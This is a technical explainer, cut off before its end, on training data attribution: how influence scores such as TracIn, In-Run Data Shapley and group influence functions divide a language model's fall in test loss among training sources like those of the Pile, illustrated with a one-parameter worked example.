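# Measuring how much each training source contributes to a model's test loss during training

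## What it means for a source to contribute to test loss

Developers usually train a language model on a mixture of text sources, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Training data attribution is the study of how much each part of that data affected the resulting model. One branch measures how whole sources affect the model's prediction error on text kept out of training. A source's influence score estimates how far the source lowered or raised that error over a whole training run or part of one. This effect can be defined in at least three ways, and a source can score high under one definition and near zero under another.

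### A training run on the Pile

The Pile is a public collection of mostly English text. It makes a good running example because its make-up is open, as are many of the models trained on it. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes its 22 sources, which total 825 GiB. By bytes, the final mixture is 18.11% Pile-CC (a filtered crawl of the web), 8.96% scientific papers from ArXiv, 7.59% code from GitHub and 1.53% English Wikipedia. These weights differ from the raw sizes because some sources are repeated. GitHub is larger on disk than ArXiv (95 GiB against 56), but one full pass over the Pile includes GitHub once, ArXiv twice and Wikipedia three times. Token share is therefore a fairer measure of a source's size. It is the fraction of all training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) that came from the source, counting repeats.

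For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 language models on the Pile or a deduplicated copy of it. The models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model predicts. Each training step uses a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. If each source's share of the tokens is about the same as its share of the bytes, an average batch contains the equivalent of about 185 sequences from Pile-CC, 92 from ArXiv and 16 from Wikipedia.

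For each position in a sequence, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average, over positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A position adds little to the loss if the model was confident in the right token, and a lot if it was confident in a wrong one. In an experiment in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024), the small language model GPT-2 reached a test loss of 3.75, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about one in 43.

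The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. Training moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. In its plainest form, gradient descent, the step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \, \frac{1}{|B_t|} \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

where $w_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $\nabla \ell(w_t, z)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $z$, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The step is a sum with one term per example, and each example has a known source. Most of what follows depends on that. Biderman and colleagues in fact used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's movement by running averages of past gradients, and there the terms no longer separate so cleanly.

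Test loss is the model's average loss on a chosen set of held-out examples. Many attribution papers call it validation loss. For the Pile, Gao and colleagues held out two random samples, each 0.1% of the data, for validation and testing. A source's contribution depends on which test set is used. A random sample of the Pile is about 18% web crawl, which gives Pile-CC an advantage, whereas ArXiv would probably help more on held-out mathematics. With 22 sources and a separate held-out set for each, a complete account of a single moment in training would need 484 numbers, one for each pair of source and test set.

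A training step on one text can change the loss on another because both losses depend on the same parameters. The gradient alignment between a training example and the test loss is the dot product of their gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. When it is positive, a small enough gradient descent step on the example lowers the test loss. Over longer steps, the gradients themselves change, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes that change. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about five quadrillion for the smallest Pythia model, so methods that need it compute its products with vectors instead of the full matrix. On a single example, such a product takes about as long to compute as a gradient.

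A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters from some point in training. Biderman and colleagues kept 154 for each model: one at the start, ten spread over the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps. They also released a tool that shows exactly which data went into each batch. An outsider can load the model from step 60,000, for example, and compute the gradient of any source at that point.

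### Three questions

Suppose that over such a run the test loss falls from 11 to 3, and that someone asks what ArXiv contributed.

The accounting question is, for the run as it happened, how many of those 8 points came from the parts of steps that ArXiv text supplied. Accounting scores address it by dividing the observed change in loss among the data used at each step. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that the division is exact in the simplest case, with one example per step: each example gets the fall in test loss on the steps that used it, and the scores add up to the whole fall. In real batches, ArXiv shares nearly every step with Pile-CC and the other sources, and there is no single obvious way to split a step's effect among them.

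The removal question compares two training runs, one with a source such as ArXiv and one without it. The removal effect is how much higher the test loss ends up in the run without it. Retraining measures this effect directly but requires another run for every source, while group influence estimates it from the finished model alone. The comparison also has to specify whether the run without ArXiv stops 9% sooner or fills the gap with more web pages, since those are different experiments. Even two runs of the same recipe end at slightly different losses if their random seeds differ. Wang and colleagues consider this a drawback of retraining for studying one particular model, because retraining measures data's average value to a training procedure, while their accounting score applies to a single run.

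The reweighting question is about the effect of a small change to the mixture at one point in training, such as including slightly more ArXiv from step 60,000 onward. Gradient alignment at that checkpoint gives the immediate effect on the test loss, but not the effect at the end of the run, 83,000 steps later.

Influence functions sit awkwardly between removal and reweighting, which I suspect is a large part of why people confuse the two.

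Influence functions give the rate at which a fully trained model would change as the weight of an example in the training objective changes. Researchers extrapolate this rate linearly to a weight of zero to estimate the effect of removing the example. This estimate is unreliable for neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that it matches retraining from scratch poorly. It much better matches the result of starting from the trained parameters and adjusting the model to fit one example less closely while keeping its other predictions nearly unchanged.

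The answers can differ widely. Suppose the mixture contains equal amounts of two nearly identical web crawls, A and B. An accounting score might give each of them 3 of the 8 points. Leaving out A might raise the final loss by perhaps 0.1, because B supplies almost everything A did. Giving A a little extra weight late in training might do nothing, because the model has already learned what it can from web text for this test set. All three figures are correct. Garima and colleagues treat near-copies as a reason to prefer accounting, since deletion makes influential data look useless. That seems right for dividing credit, but a developer deciding whether to pay for crawl A needs to know how much the loss would rise without it, which here is 0.1.

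Accounting can also understate how much removing a source would hurt the model. Simple text early in a run may build abilities that the model needs to learn from difficult text later, but an accounting score attributes the later gain to the difficult text. Only a run without the simple text would show how much of that gain depended on it.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing the mixture are generally distinct interventions, so an estimate of one's effect does not justify conclusions about another's. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) adds that when two methods rank the same data differently, one may be a poor approximation, or both may be good approximations to different quantities. More computation helps only in the first case.

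### From robust statistics to language models

The oldest of these tools predates modern neural networks. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of a statistical estimator, to measure how sensitive the estimator is to small changes in the data. For example, a sample's mean moves without limit as one observation grows, unlike a trimmed mean, which discards the extremes.

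Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning, mainly by showing how to compute it without forming the Hessian. They also compared its predictions with the results of retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, the predicted and actual changes in test loss agreed closely on the 500 images with the largest predicted influence. Removing a single image is an easier test than removing many, because it barely changes the model. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, studied the harder case of whole groups, and gave dividing credit between data sources as one of their reasons.

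A second line of work uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treated pieces of training data as the players and the model's performance as the payoff. The value of a piece is the weighted average improvement from adding it to each possible subset of the other data. They valued sources as well as individuals, in models that predicted disease from the records of 22 British health centres. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. They guessed that this was because age, the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, did not separate the diagnosed from the healthy among that centre's patients. An exact calculation for 22 sources needs a model for each of about 4.2 million subsets, so they estimated the values from a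 sample. Even sampling would take too much computation for a large language model.

TracIn, which Garima and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids retraining by following the test loss through one run, using saved checkpoints to approximate the full sequence of steps. Researchers had applied influence functions only to models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters until a team at Anthropic applied them to one with 52 billion, as the company reported in *Tracing model outputs to the training data*. The team looked for individual sequences behind particular outputs. Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring the contribution of each source. They scored text while GPT-2 trained on a version of the Pile without its copyrighted material, then added up the scores within each of that dataset's 16 sources. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*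 (2026) measures how far each example brought the parameters towards their final values instead of using test loss.

### Who wants the figures

Developers choosing a data mixture want to know which sources are worth including, but a source's past contribution can differ from its future value. Matlin and colleagues point out that data which helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, while data with little effect so far may become useful later. A developer in the middle of a training run therefore has more use for estimates of how reweighting the sources would change test loss than for a record of their past contributions.

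Data owners care about the history. Ghorbani and Zou began from the proposal that people should be paid for the data they generate, and Wang and colleagues cite the *New York Times* lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. Scores that add up to a fixed total are suitable for dividing a royalty pool, because the payments must also add up to a fixed total. Payments based on removal effects can fail badly, because the owners of crawls A and B would each receive almost nothing even though the model depends on having one of the two. However, Matlin and colleagues say explicitly that contribution does not confer permission to train on contested data.

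Interpretability researchers study how models arrive at their outputs. Anthropic, for example, wanted to know whether a model's outputs are based on memorised passages or on something more abstract. Per-source figures are too coarse to settle this, but if training on code lowered the loss on held-out mathematics, that would suggest where to look.

### Which way the sign runs

All scores below count a contribution as positive if it lowered the test loss, whatever sign the original paper used. This convention leaves the least room for error. A removal effect is positive when the loss rises without the source, so a helpful source has a positive score on both measures.

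The papers use different sign conventions, mostly because some describe adding weight to an example and others describe removing it. Koh and Liang differentiate the test loss with respect to added weight, which makes helpful examples negative, then multiply by −1/n (for n training examples) to predict the effect of removal, which makes them positive. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) puts a minus sign in front of the derivative and uses the loss on the label the model predicted, so a positive score means the example supports the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. The sign is easiest to misread in Wang and colleagues, whose formulas define the payoff of a step as the loss after it minus the loss before. Helpful data should therefore have negative values, but in their experiments they treat data with negative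 values as harmful and filter it out.

| Score | Sign for data that lowers test loss |
|---|---|
| TracIn, Garima and colleagues | positive |
| Effect of added weight, Koh and Liang | negative |
| Predicted effect of removing a group, Koh and colleagues | positive |
| Data Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou, with performance as negative loss | positive |
| In-Run Data Shapley, Wang and colleagues, formulas | negative |
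| In-Run Data Shapley, Wang and colleagues, experiments | positive |

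## Dividing the observed fall in loss among sources, step by step

Write $L(w)$ for the test loss at parameters $w$. A training run takes the parameters through a sequence $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_T$, and the total fall in test loss is the sum of the falls at the separate steps:

$$L(w_0) - L(w_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ L(w_t) - L(w_{t+1}) \right]$$

Every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum equals the left-hand side. This holds for any optimiser, even if some steps raise the loss. The remaining problem is to divide the change in loss at each step among the examples in that step's batch, which moved the parameters together.

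A model with one parameter shows most of the difficulties. The parameter $w$ starts at 0 and the test loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-10)^2$, so the model begins with a loss of 50 and would do best at $w = 10$. Each training step uses three examples from source A, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-8)^2$, and one from source B, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-12)^2$. A pulls the parameter towards 8 and B pulls it towards 12. The learning rate is 0.1 and multiplies the sum of the four gradients. (The update rule given earlier used their average. The only difference is whether $\eta_t$ already includes the division by the batch size, and the sum keeps the formulas shorter.)

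At $w = 0$ the gradient is −8 for each A example and −12 for the B example, for a total of −36. The first step therefore moves $w$ to 3.6, and the second moves it to 5.76. The test loss falls from 50 to 20.48 and then to 8.99, a total fall of 41.01 to be divided between A and B.

### The first-order score

Over a short enough step, the change in loss is roughly the slope times the distance moved. With many parameters, this becomes the dot product of the test loss gradient with the movement. Under gradient descent the movement is a sum over the batch, so the fall splits up too:

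$$L(w_t) - L(w_{t+1}) \approx -\nabla L(w_t) \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t) = \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla L(w_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

Each term on the right is the learning rate times one example's gradient alignment, and that term is the example's score for the step. A source's score is the sum over the examples that carry its label:

$$c_s(t) = \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t \cap s} \nabla L(w_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

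Plotting $c_s(t)$ against $t$ gives one curve per source. Every example has exactly one label, so the curves add up to the same total as the examples' scores. A source with more text in the batch has more terms in its sum, so we make no separate adjustment for size.

In the worked example, the test gradient at the start is −10 and A's three gradients sum to −24, so A scores 0.1 × 10 × 24 = 24 for the first step. B scores 12. The scores total 36, but the loss fell by only 29.52. The total is too high because the test loss flattens as $w$ approaches 10, while the first-order score applies the slope at the start to the whole step. Over two steps, A scores 32.45 and B scores 17.38, and their total overstates the real fall by about 21%.

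Garima and colleagues derived this formula for TracIn. Their ideal score, which uses the exact change in loss, requires training on one example per step. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls this assumption unrealistic because such training would be far too slow. For batches, Garima and colleagues divided the first-order approximation of the change among the examples. Wang and colleagues later used the name "TracIN-Ideal" for the first-order score computed at every step, and showed that it equals first-order In-Run Data Shapley, their own method. Both scores match the formula above, apart from the sign.

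*Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) describes TracIn as assigning credit for actual work done during training, in contrast to measures that rely on a counterfactual. This description is fair, but the score does not account for how later steps change the effect of that work. In the worked example, A's pull in the first step moves $w$ by 2.4. Each later step multiplies that displacement by 0.6, because a parameter that is already further along gets a weaker pull. After twenty steps, less than a ten-thousandth of the displacement remains, but A still gets full credit for it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates how removing an example from one step would change the final loss. Its formula includes a product of such factors over all the later steps, which accounting scores lack.

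### Sharing out a step when examples interact

The first-order score treats the examples in a batch as if none affected how useful the others were. In the first step of the worked example, A alone would have moved $w$ to 2.4 and lowered the loss by 21.12. B alone would have moved it to 1.2 and lowered the loss by 11.28. These falls sum to 32.40, which is 2.88 more than the fall A and B produced together. This difference is the interaction between them, and a complete account has to assign it to A, B or both.

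The Shapley value resolves this by averaging each source's contribution over the possible orders of joining the step. If A joins first, A gets 21.12 and B gets the remaining 8.40. If B joins first, B gets 11.28 and A gets 18.24. The averages are 19.68 for A and 9.84 for B, which add up to the observed 29.52. The amounts A and B get when each joins first add up to 2.88 more than the observed fall, and averaging subtracts half of that excess from each.

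Wang and colleagues apply this rule to every step of a run. The players are the examples in the batch, and the payoff of a subset is the change in test loss if only that subset had supplied the update from $w_t$. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Null player: an example that changes nothing, whatever else is in the update, scores zero. Examples outside the batch fall under this condition.
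- Symmetry: two examples score the same if swapping one for the other never changes the payoff.
- Linearity: the score for a sum of payoffs is the sum of the scores for each.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the payoff of the whole batch.

The last two properties, efficiency and linearity, explain why the scores add up to the total change in loss. Efficiency makes the scores for one step add up to the fall in loss at that step. Linearity means these scores can be added across steps to give the total fall. Scores can also be added across test examples, so a source's score on a test set is the sum of its scores on the individual examples.

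These guarantees apply only to one step at a time. At each step, a subset's payoff is computed from the parameters reached by training on the full batches. The sum of its payoffs over steps can therefore differ from the loss change of a run that used only that subset, although Wang and colleagues suggest reading it that way. In the worked example, A's payoffs over the two steps total 28.70, whereas training on A alone for two steps would lower the test loss by 32.48. Symmetry also applies only within a step, so two identical documents get equal scores if they are in the same batch, but not necessarily if one arrives at step 1,000 and the other at step 100,000.

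### The second-order formula

An exact calculation needs the payoff of every subset of the batch. A batch of 16 has 65,536 subsets, and for Pythia's batches of 1,024 the count has 309 digits. Wang and colleagues avoid the enumeration by expanding the loss to second order, which adds a term for curvature. With the report's sign convention, the payoff of a subset $S$ becomes

$$v_t(S) = \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \nabla L \cdot \nabla \ell(z) - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \Big( \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(z) \Big)^{\!\top} H_t \Big( \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(z) \Big)$$

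where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the test loss and every gradient is taken at $w_t$. Multiplying out the last part gives one term for each example on its own and one for each pair. When an example $z$ joins the update, it brings its own terms and a pair term with every example already present. In a random order, any other example comes before $z$ exactly half of the time, so $z$ bears half of each of its pair terms. Collecting everything gives the Shapley value:

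$$\phi_z(t) = \eta_t \nabla L \cdot \nabla \ell(z) - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \, \nabla \ell(z)^{\top} H_t \sum_{j \in B_t} \nabla \ell(j)$$

The Hessian in the worked example is 1. A's score for the first step is 24 − 0.005 × 24 × 36 = 19.68, and B's is 12 − 0.005 × 12 × 36 = 9.84. Averaging over orders gives the same scores. The second step adds 7.02 for A and 4.47 for B. After two steps A has 26.70 and B has 14.31, which add up to the whole fall of 41.01. The match is exact because the test loss is quadratic. For a neural network, an error remains that shrinks with the cube of the learning rate.

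A simpler version appears in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026), which discusses GREATS, a method for choosing examples within a batch. If the identity matrix replaces the Hessian, the curvature term in the payoff is half the squared length of the step. This penalty grows when examples push in the same direction and lengthen the step, and shrinks when they push in opposite directions and shorten it.

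The second-order score is also roughly an example's push multiplied by the average of the test gradients before and after the step, because the Hessian times the step is roughly the change in the test gradient. In the first step of the example, the test gradient goes from −10 to −6.4, with an average of −8.2. A's push of 2.4 times 8.2 is again 19.68. As the test loss flattens during the step, the correction lowers each example's score in proportion to how far the example pushed in the directions that flattened.

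Wang and colleagues describe the interaction term as a measure of uniqueness, since a document with many copies in the training set would have a large interaction term and a lower score. This is right for copies in the same batch, but the sum covers only that batch. In a Pythia run of 143,000 steps, a given copy of a document has about a one in 143,000 chance of landing in the same batch as another. If they land in different batches, the earlier copy still lowers the later one's score, but through the gradient, which is probably smaller because the model has already learned from the text. The first copy therefore tends to get more of the credit, even though the two are equally unique.

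Treating each source as a single player gives it the same score as summing the scores of its examples, because the formula contains only pair terms. When both members of a pair belong to one source, that source receives both halves of the term. Shapley values do not always have this property. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "shell company attack", in which a data owner gains credit by splitting one dataset among several nominal owners. Its example uses two groups of 100 points from the same distribution, one of which the attacker divides into as many as four parts.

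Suppose two owners each hold a group of data, and any one part of that data would be enough to train a perfect classifier. If neither group is divided, each owner gets half of the credit. If the second owner splits their group into four, there are five equal parts with a fifth of the credit each, so the second owner gets four fifths. With additive scores, an owner can't gain credit by splitting their data. If half of Pile-CC were relabelled as a new source, some of its credit would move to the new label, but the two scores would add up to exactly Pile-CC's original score.

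### The ghost dot-product

Ordinary training computes only the sum of the gradients over a batch, but the scores require each example's own alignment with the test loss. Computing every gradient separately wastes a graphics processor's ability to handle many examples at once. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues found that computing the first-order scores directly slowed the training of GPT-2 Small on a single A100 processor from 76.2 examples per second to 4.2.

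Their solution, the ghost dot-product, takes advantage of the structure of a gradient in a linear layer, the kind of layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, runs the batch forward through the network and then passes error signals backward. For one example, let $a$ be the list of inputs to the layer and $b$ the list of error signals at its outputs. The gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $k$ is then $a_j b_k$. The dot product of two examples' gradients therefore factorises:

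$$\sum_{j,k} (a_j b_k)(a'_j b'_k) = (a \cdot a')(b \cdot b')$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two dot products of length 1,000 replace one of length a million. Backpropagation has already produced $a$ and $b$ for every example, so the method only has to combine them and add the results across layers. The name comes from "ghost clipping", a technique from privacy research that computes the norm of each example's gradient without forming the gradient.

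A text sequence of $T$ tokens has inputs and error signals at every position, so the dot product becomes a sum over all pairs of positions. Wang and colleagues calculate that the factorised form saves memory only when $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. With their sequences of 1,024 tokens, that means layers with more than about 2.1 million weights. For smaller layers, it is better to compute each example's gradient for that layer and then take the dot product. Both methods need only one pass of backpropagation.

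The test example also has to go through the network. Wang and colleagues add it to the training batch, so that a single pass produces everything needed to compute the scores. They then build the parameter update using only the stored pieces from the training examples, which keeps the model from learning the test text.

The second-order score contains the Hessian, but computing it takes only one extra backward pass per batch, because the vector $H_t \sum_j \nabla \ell(j)$ is the same for every example in the batch. The measured speeds fit this. Training ran at 70.5 examples per second with first-order scores, about 7% slower than ordinary training, and at 34.4 with second-order scores, a little over twice the time of ordinary training. Wang and colleagues write that both are more than 30 times faster than direct computation, but their published speeds give factors of about 17 and 19.

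Their experiments stop at a model with 410 million parameters. *PRISM* (2026), which uses the same factorisation to choose training batches, describes it as a way to scale these dot products to large transformers. The test data must also exist before training begins, which is a bigger practical restriction. Using several test sets takes more compute than using one. Scoring against a separate held-out set for each of the Pile's 22 sources would add at least 22 sequences to every pass. That is about 2% extra for a batch of 1,024, but it would more than double a batch of 16. One sequence per test set would also give noisy scores, since the variance of the estimated alignment depends on the number of test examples.

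### Scores from saved checkpoints

Someone who thinks of a new test set after the run can fall back on checkpoints. Garima and colleagues call this variant TracInCP. It takes the gradient alignment at each saved checkpoint, multiplies it by the learning rate and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{c \in C} \eta_c \, \nabla L(w_c) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_c, z)$$

where $C$ is the set of saved checkpoints.

This approximates the full score only if training uses each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. That is plausible for a small image dataset with one checkpoint per pass, but language models often see most of their text only once in the entire run. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) extends the score to whole datasets by summing over their examples. For sources, one can easily avoid the once-per-interval assumption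 by estimating a source's average gradient from a sample and multiplying its alignment by the number of examples the source supplied in that interval.

This takes little compute because dot products are linear. At each Pythia checkpoint, 22 average gradients for the sources and 22 for the test sets would be enough to compute the dot products for all 484 pairs. With 1,000 sequences per average, the work is comparable to about 43 training steps, and the later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* uses more compute because it calculates the alignment of every training example with held-out text from four domains.

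Estimates from checkpoints can be inaccurate because the parameters keep moving between them. Suppose we saved only the parameters from before and after the first two steps of the worked example. Applying the slopes at $w = 0$ to both steps gives A 48 and B 24, a total of 72. Garima and colleagues use the checkpoint after the interval, here $w = 5.76$, which gives A 5.70 and B 5.29, a total of 11. The loss actually fell by 41. The split between the sources is also off. A's share is 67% with the early checkpoint and 52% with the late one, compared with 65% in the second-order scores.

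The choice of checkpoints therefore matters a great deal. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods of rapid improvement were more informative than the same number of evenly spaced ones. Scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of the run matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. This makes Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints useful. Wang and colleagues consider it unclear which checkpoints to pick for language models in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that scores from just one checkpoint agree poorly with retraining.

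Garima and colleagues defend the checkpoint version on the grounds that it ignores the order in which one run visited the examples, since another run would have used a different order. It can also score text that the model never trained on, by estimating what effect the text would have had at those checkpoints. Both properties are reasonable to want, but the resulting scores describe a training recipe, or a hypothetical addition to it, and no longer account for the fall in loss in one particular run.

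Some popular variants produce scores that no longer add up to the fall in loss. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, replaces the dot product with cosine similarity, which divides out the lengths of the two gradients. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that this stops long answers from dominating the ranking through the size of their gradients. However, the length of an example's gradient also determines how far the example moved the model. In the first step of the worked example, all four cosines equal 1, so A would score 3 and B would score 1, although A's actual share of the fall was only twice B's.

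### How large the errors are

Garima and colleagues proposed checking the scores by comparing their sum at a step with the measured change in test loss. For their digit classifier, which had 240,000 parameters, the correlation between the two over 100 test images was 0.978.

Wang and colleagues reported in their 2024 preprint that, for GPT-2, the first-order approximation is generally within 10% of the true change in test loss at a step, and the second-order approximation within 4%. They drew 20 random subsets of a batch, applied each as a gradient descent step and compared the real change in test loss with the two approximations. Before averaging, they discarded 20% of the results as outliers, because a true change close to zero inflates the relative error. These errors are for a learning rate of 0.0001. At 0.001 they were under 5% and 2%, although mathematically the errors should grow with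 the learning rate. Wang and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the difficulty of measuring very small changes.

In the published version, Wang and colleagues report correlations instead of percentages. The rank correlation between the first-order approximation and the true change is above 0.94, and they find that adding the second-order term doesn't notably improve it. They also estimated Shapley values for a batch of 16 by sampling 1,000 random orders. The rank correlation between these estimates and the values from their formulas was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest used in the training run, and fell to 0.79 at 0.005. Curvature matters when steps are large, as in the worked example, where a single step covers 40% of the distance to the resting point. At ordinary learning rates, the first-order score seems accurate enough that doubling the training time is hard to justify.

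A high rank correlation is enough for finding the worst documents in a dataset, one use Wang and colleagues have in mind, but dividing the fall in loss among sources also requires accurate amounts. If every score were 21% too high, the rank correlation would still be perfect. The tests also use a plain gradient descent step, while the model was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so they don't measure the error from this mismatch. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, have since built a version for Adam that runs at about 95% of ordinary training speed.

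### Per-step and cumulative curves

A source's score can be plotted in two ways, and the two plots can look quite different. A per-step curve shows what the source contributed at each step. A cumulative curve adds up everything so far. The second-order scores of the worked example show both:

| Step | $w$ after | Test loss after | A, this step | B, this step | A, cumulative | B, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
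| 1 | 3.60 | 20.48 | 19.68 | 9.84 | 19.68 | 9.84 |
| 2 | 5.76 | 8.99 | 7.02 | 4.47 | 26.70 | 14.31 |
| 3 | 7.06 | 4.33 | 2.41 | 2.24 | 29.12 | 16.55 |
| 4 | 7.83 | 2.35 | 0.72 | 1.26 | 29.84 | 17.81 |
| 5 | 8.30 | 1.44 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 29.94 | 18.62 |
| 6 | 8.58 | 1.01 | −0.14 | 0.58 | 29.80 | 19.20 |
| 30 | 9.00 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 22.7 | 26.8 |
| 200 | 9.00 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −28.3 | 77.8 |

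B contributes more than A from the fourth step onward, but its cumulative curve does not overtake A's until step 24. By the end of the fifth step, $w$ has passed 8. A now pulls $w$ back, away from the test optimum at 10, so A's contribution is negative from the sixth step on, even though its examples have not changed.

The parameter settles at 9, where three pulls of strength 1 towards 8 balance one pull of strength 3 towards 12. The scores stay nonzero there, because at every step A still pushes the test loss up by 0.3 and B pushes it down by 0.3. Their cumulative curves therefore keep moving apart for as long as training continues, even though the parameter no longer changes. After 108 steps, B's total exceeds 50, the entire loss at the start.

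A language model never settles this neatly, and most training schedules slow the drift by lowering the learning rate. In the GPT-2 run, the learning rate fell from 0.0006 to 0.00006, so the same opposing gradients would produce a tenth as much drift at the end. But gradients from different sources may still oppose each other late in training, so the sources' contributions can add up to large totals of opposite sign while the test loss barely changes.

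Per-step curves avoid this build-up but are noisy, because a small source such as Wikipedia supplies only a few sequences to each batch. Adding up the scores over a window of, say, 1,000 steps smooths out much of the noise. The sum equals the difference between the cumulative curve's values at the window's start and end.

For GPT-2, Wang and colleagues plot each source's percentage of the cumulative total and leave out any source whose total is below zero. On such a chart, A would vanish at step 106 and B would jump to 100%, although nothing about the model changed at that point. They also plot the average score per example, which removes the effect of a source's size. In the first step of the worked example, A's three examples average 6.56, while B's one example scores 9.84.

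A cumulative score therefore means little without the interval it covers. The model is the same at steps 30 and 200, with $w = 9$ and a test loss of 0.50, but A's total falls from 22.7 to −28.3 between them.

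## Estimating what would happen without a source

Over the first two steps of the worked example, source B has an accounting score of 14.31. Running the same two steps on A's three examples alone takes $w$ to 4.08 instead of 5.76, and the test loss ends at 17.52 instead of 8.99. The difference in test loss, 8.53, is B's removal effect. A's accounting score is 26.70 and its removal effect is 20.81.

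The removal effects are smaller because the remaining source partly makes up for the missing one. Without B, $w$ is further from 8 after the first step, so A moves it by 1.68 in the second step instead of 1.32. Accounting scores don't reflect this compensation.

For a language model, researchers can estimate removal effects from the gradients and curvature of a single run instead of retraining.

### From a small reweighting to a whole source

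Suppose training has reached the minimum $\hat w$ of the summed training loss. Now reduce the weight of every example in source $s$ by a fraction $\epsilon$ and find the new minimum:

$$\hat w(\epsilon) = \arg\min_w \Big[ \sum_{z} \ell(w, z) - \epsilon \sum_{z \in s} \ell(w, z) \Big]$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the source has its full weight, and at $\epsilon = 1$ it is gone. The gradient of the expression in brackets is zero at every such minimum. Differentiating that condition at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

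$$H \, \frac{d\hat w}{d\epsilon} = g_s, \qquad g_s = \sum_{z \in s} \nabla \ell(\hat w, z)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the whole training loss, whereas the second-order accounting score used the Hessian of the test loss. Solving for the movement of the parameters and multiplying by the test gradient gives the group influence of the source:

$$I_s = \nabla L(\hat w)^{\top} H^{-1} g_s$$

This is the rate at which the test loss rises as the source loses weight. Koh and colleagues use it to predict the effect of removing the source entirely, by extrapolating linearly from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = 1$. Removing the source pushes the parameters along its summed gradient. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a parameter change, which is large in directions where the training loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. The test gradient then converts the parameter change into a change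 in test loss.

At a minimum of the training loss with no regularisation term, the gradients of all the sources add up to zero, and so do their group influences. If one source has a positive score, at least one other must have a negative score, however much the model learned from both, so group influence can't divide a fall in loss among the sources.

The inverse Hessian takes the most computation, but the product $q = H^{-1} \nabla L$ does not depend on the source. An example's score is the dot product of $q$ with the example's gradient, and a source's score is the sum of its examples' scores. Computing $q$ once is therefore enough to score all 22 sources of the Pile on one test set, though each further test set needs its own $q$.

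A group's influence score is the sum of its examples' scores, because the same matrix multiplies every example's gradient. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out that a sum near zero may come from examples that all have little influence, or from examples with strong influences that cancel out. They measure the spread as half the variance of the examples' scores. For a source as varied as a web crawl, the spread seems worth reporting next to the total, since the individual scores are already available.

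### Making the inverse affordable

Koh and Liang approximated the inverse product by multiplying a vector by the Hessian again and again. Accurate results often need thousands of repetitions, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the technical paper on Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. The paper instead uses EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which builds a compact substitute for the curvature matrix and inverts that. It works in four steps:

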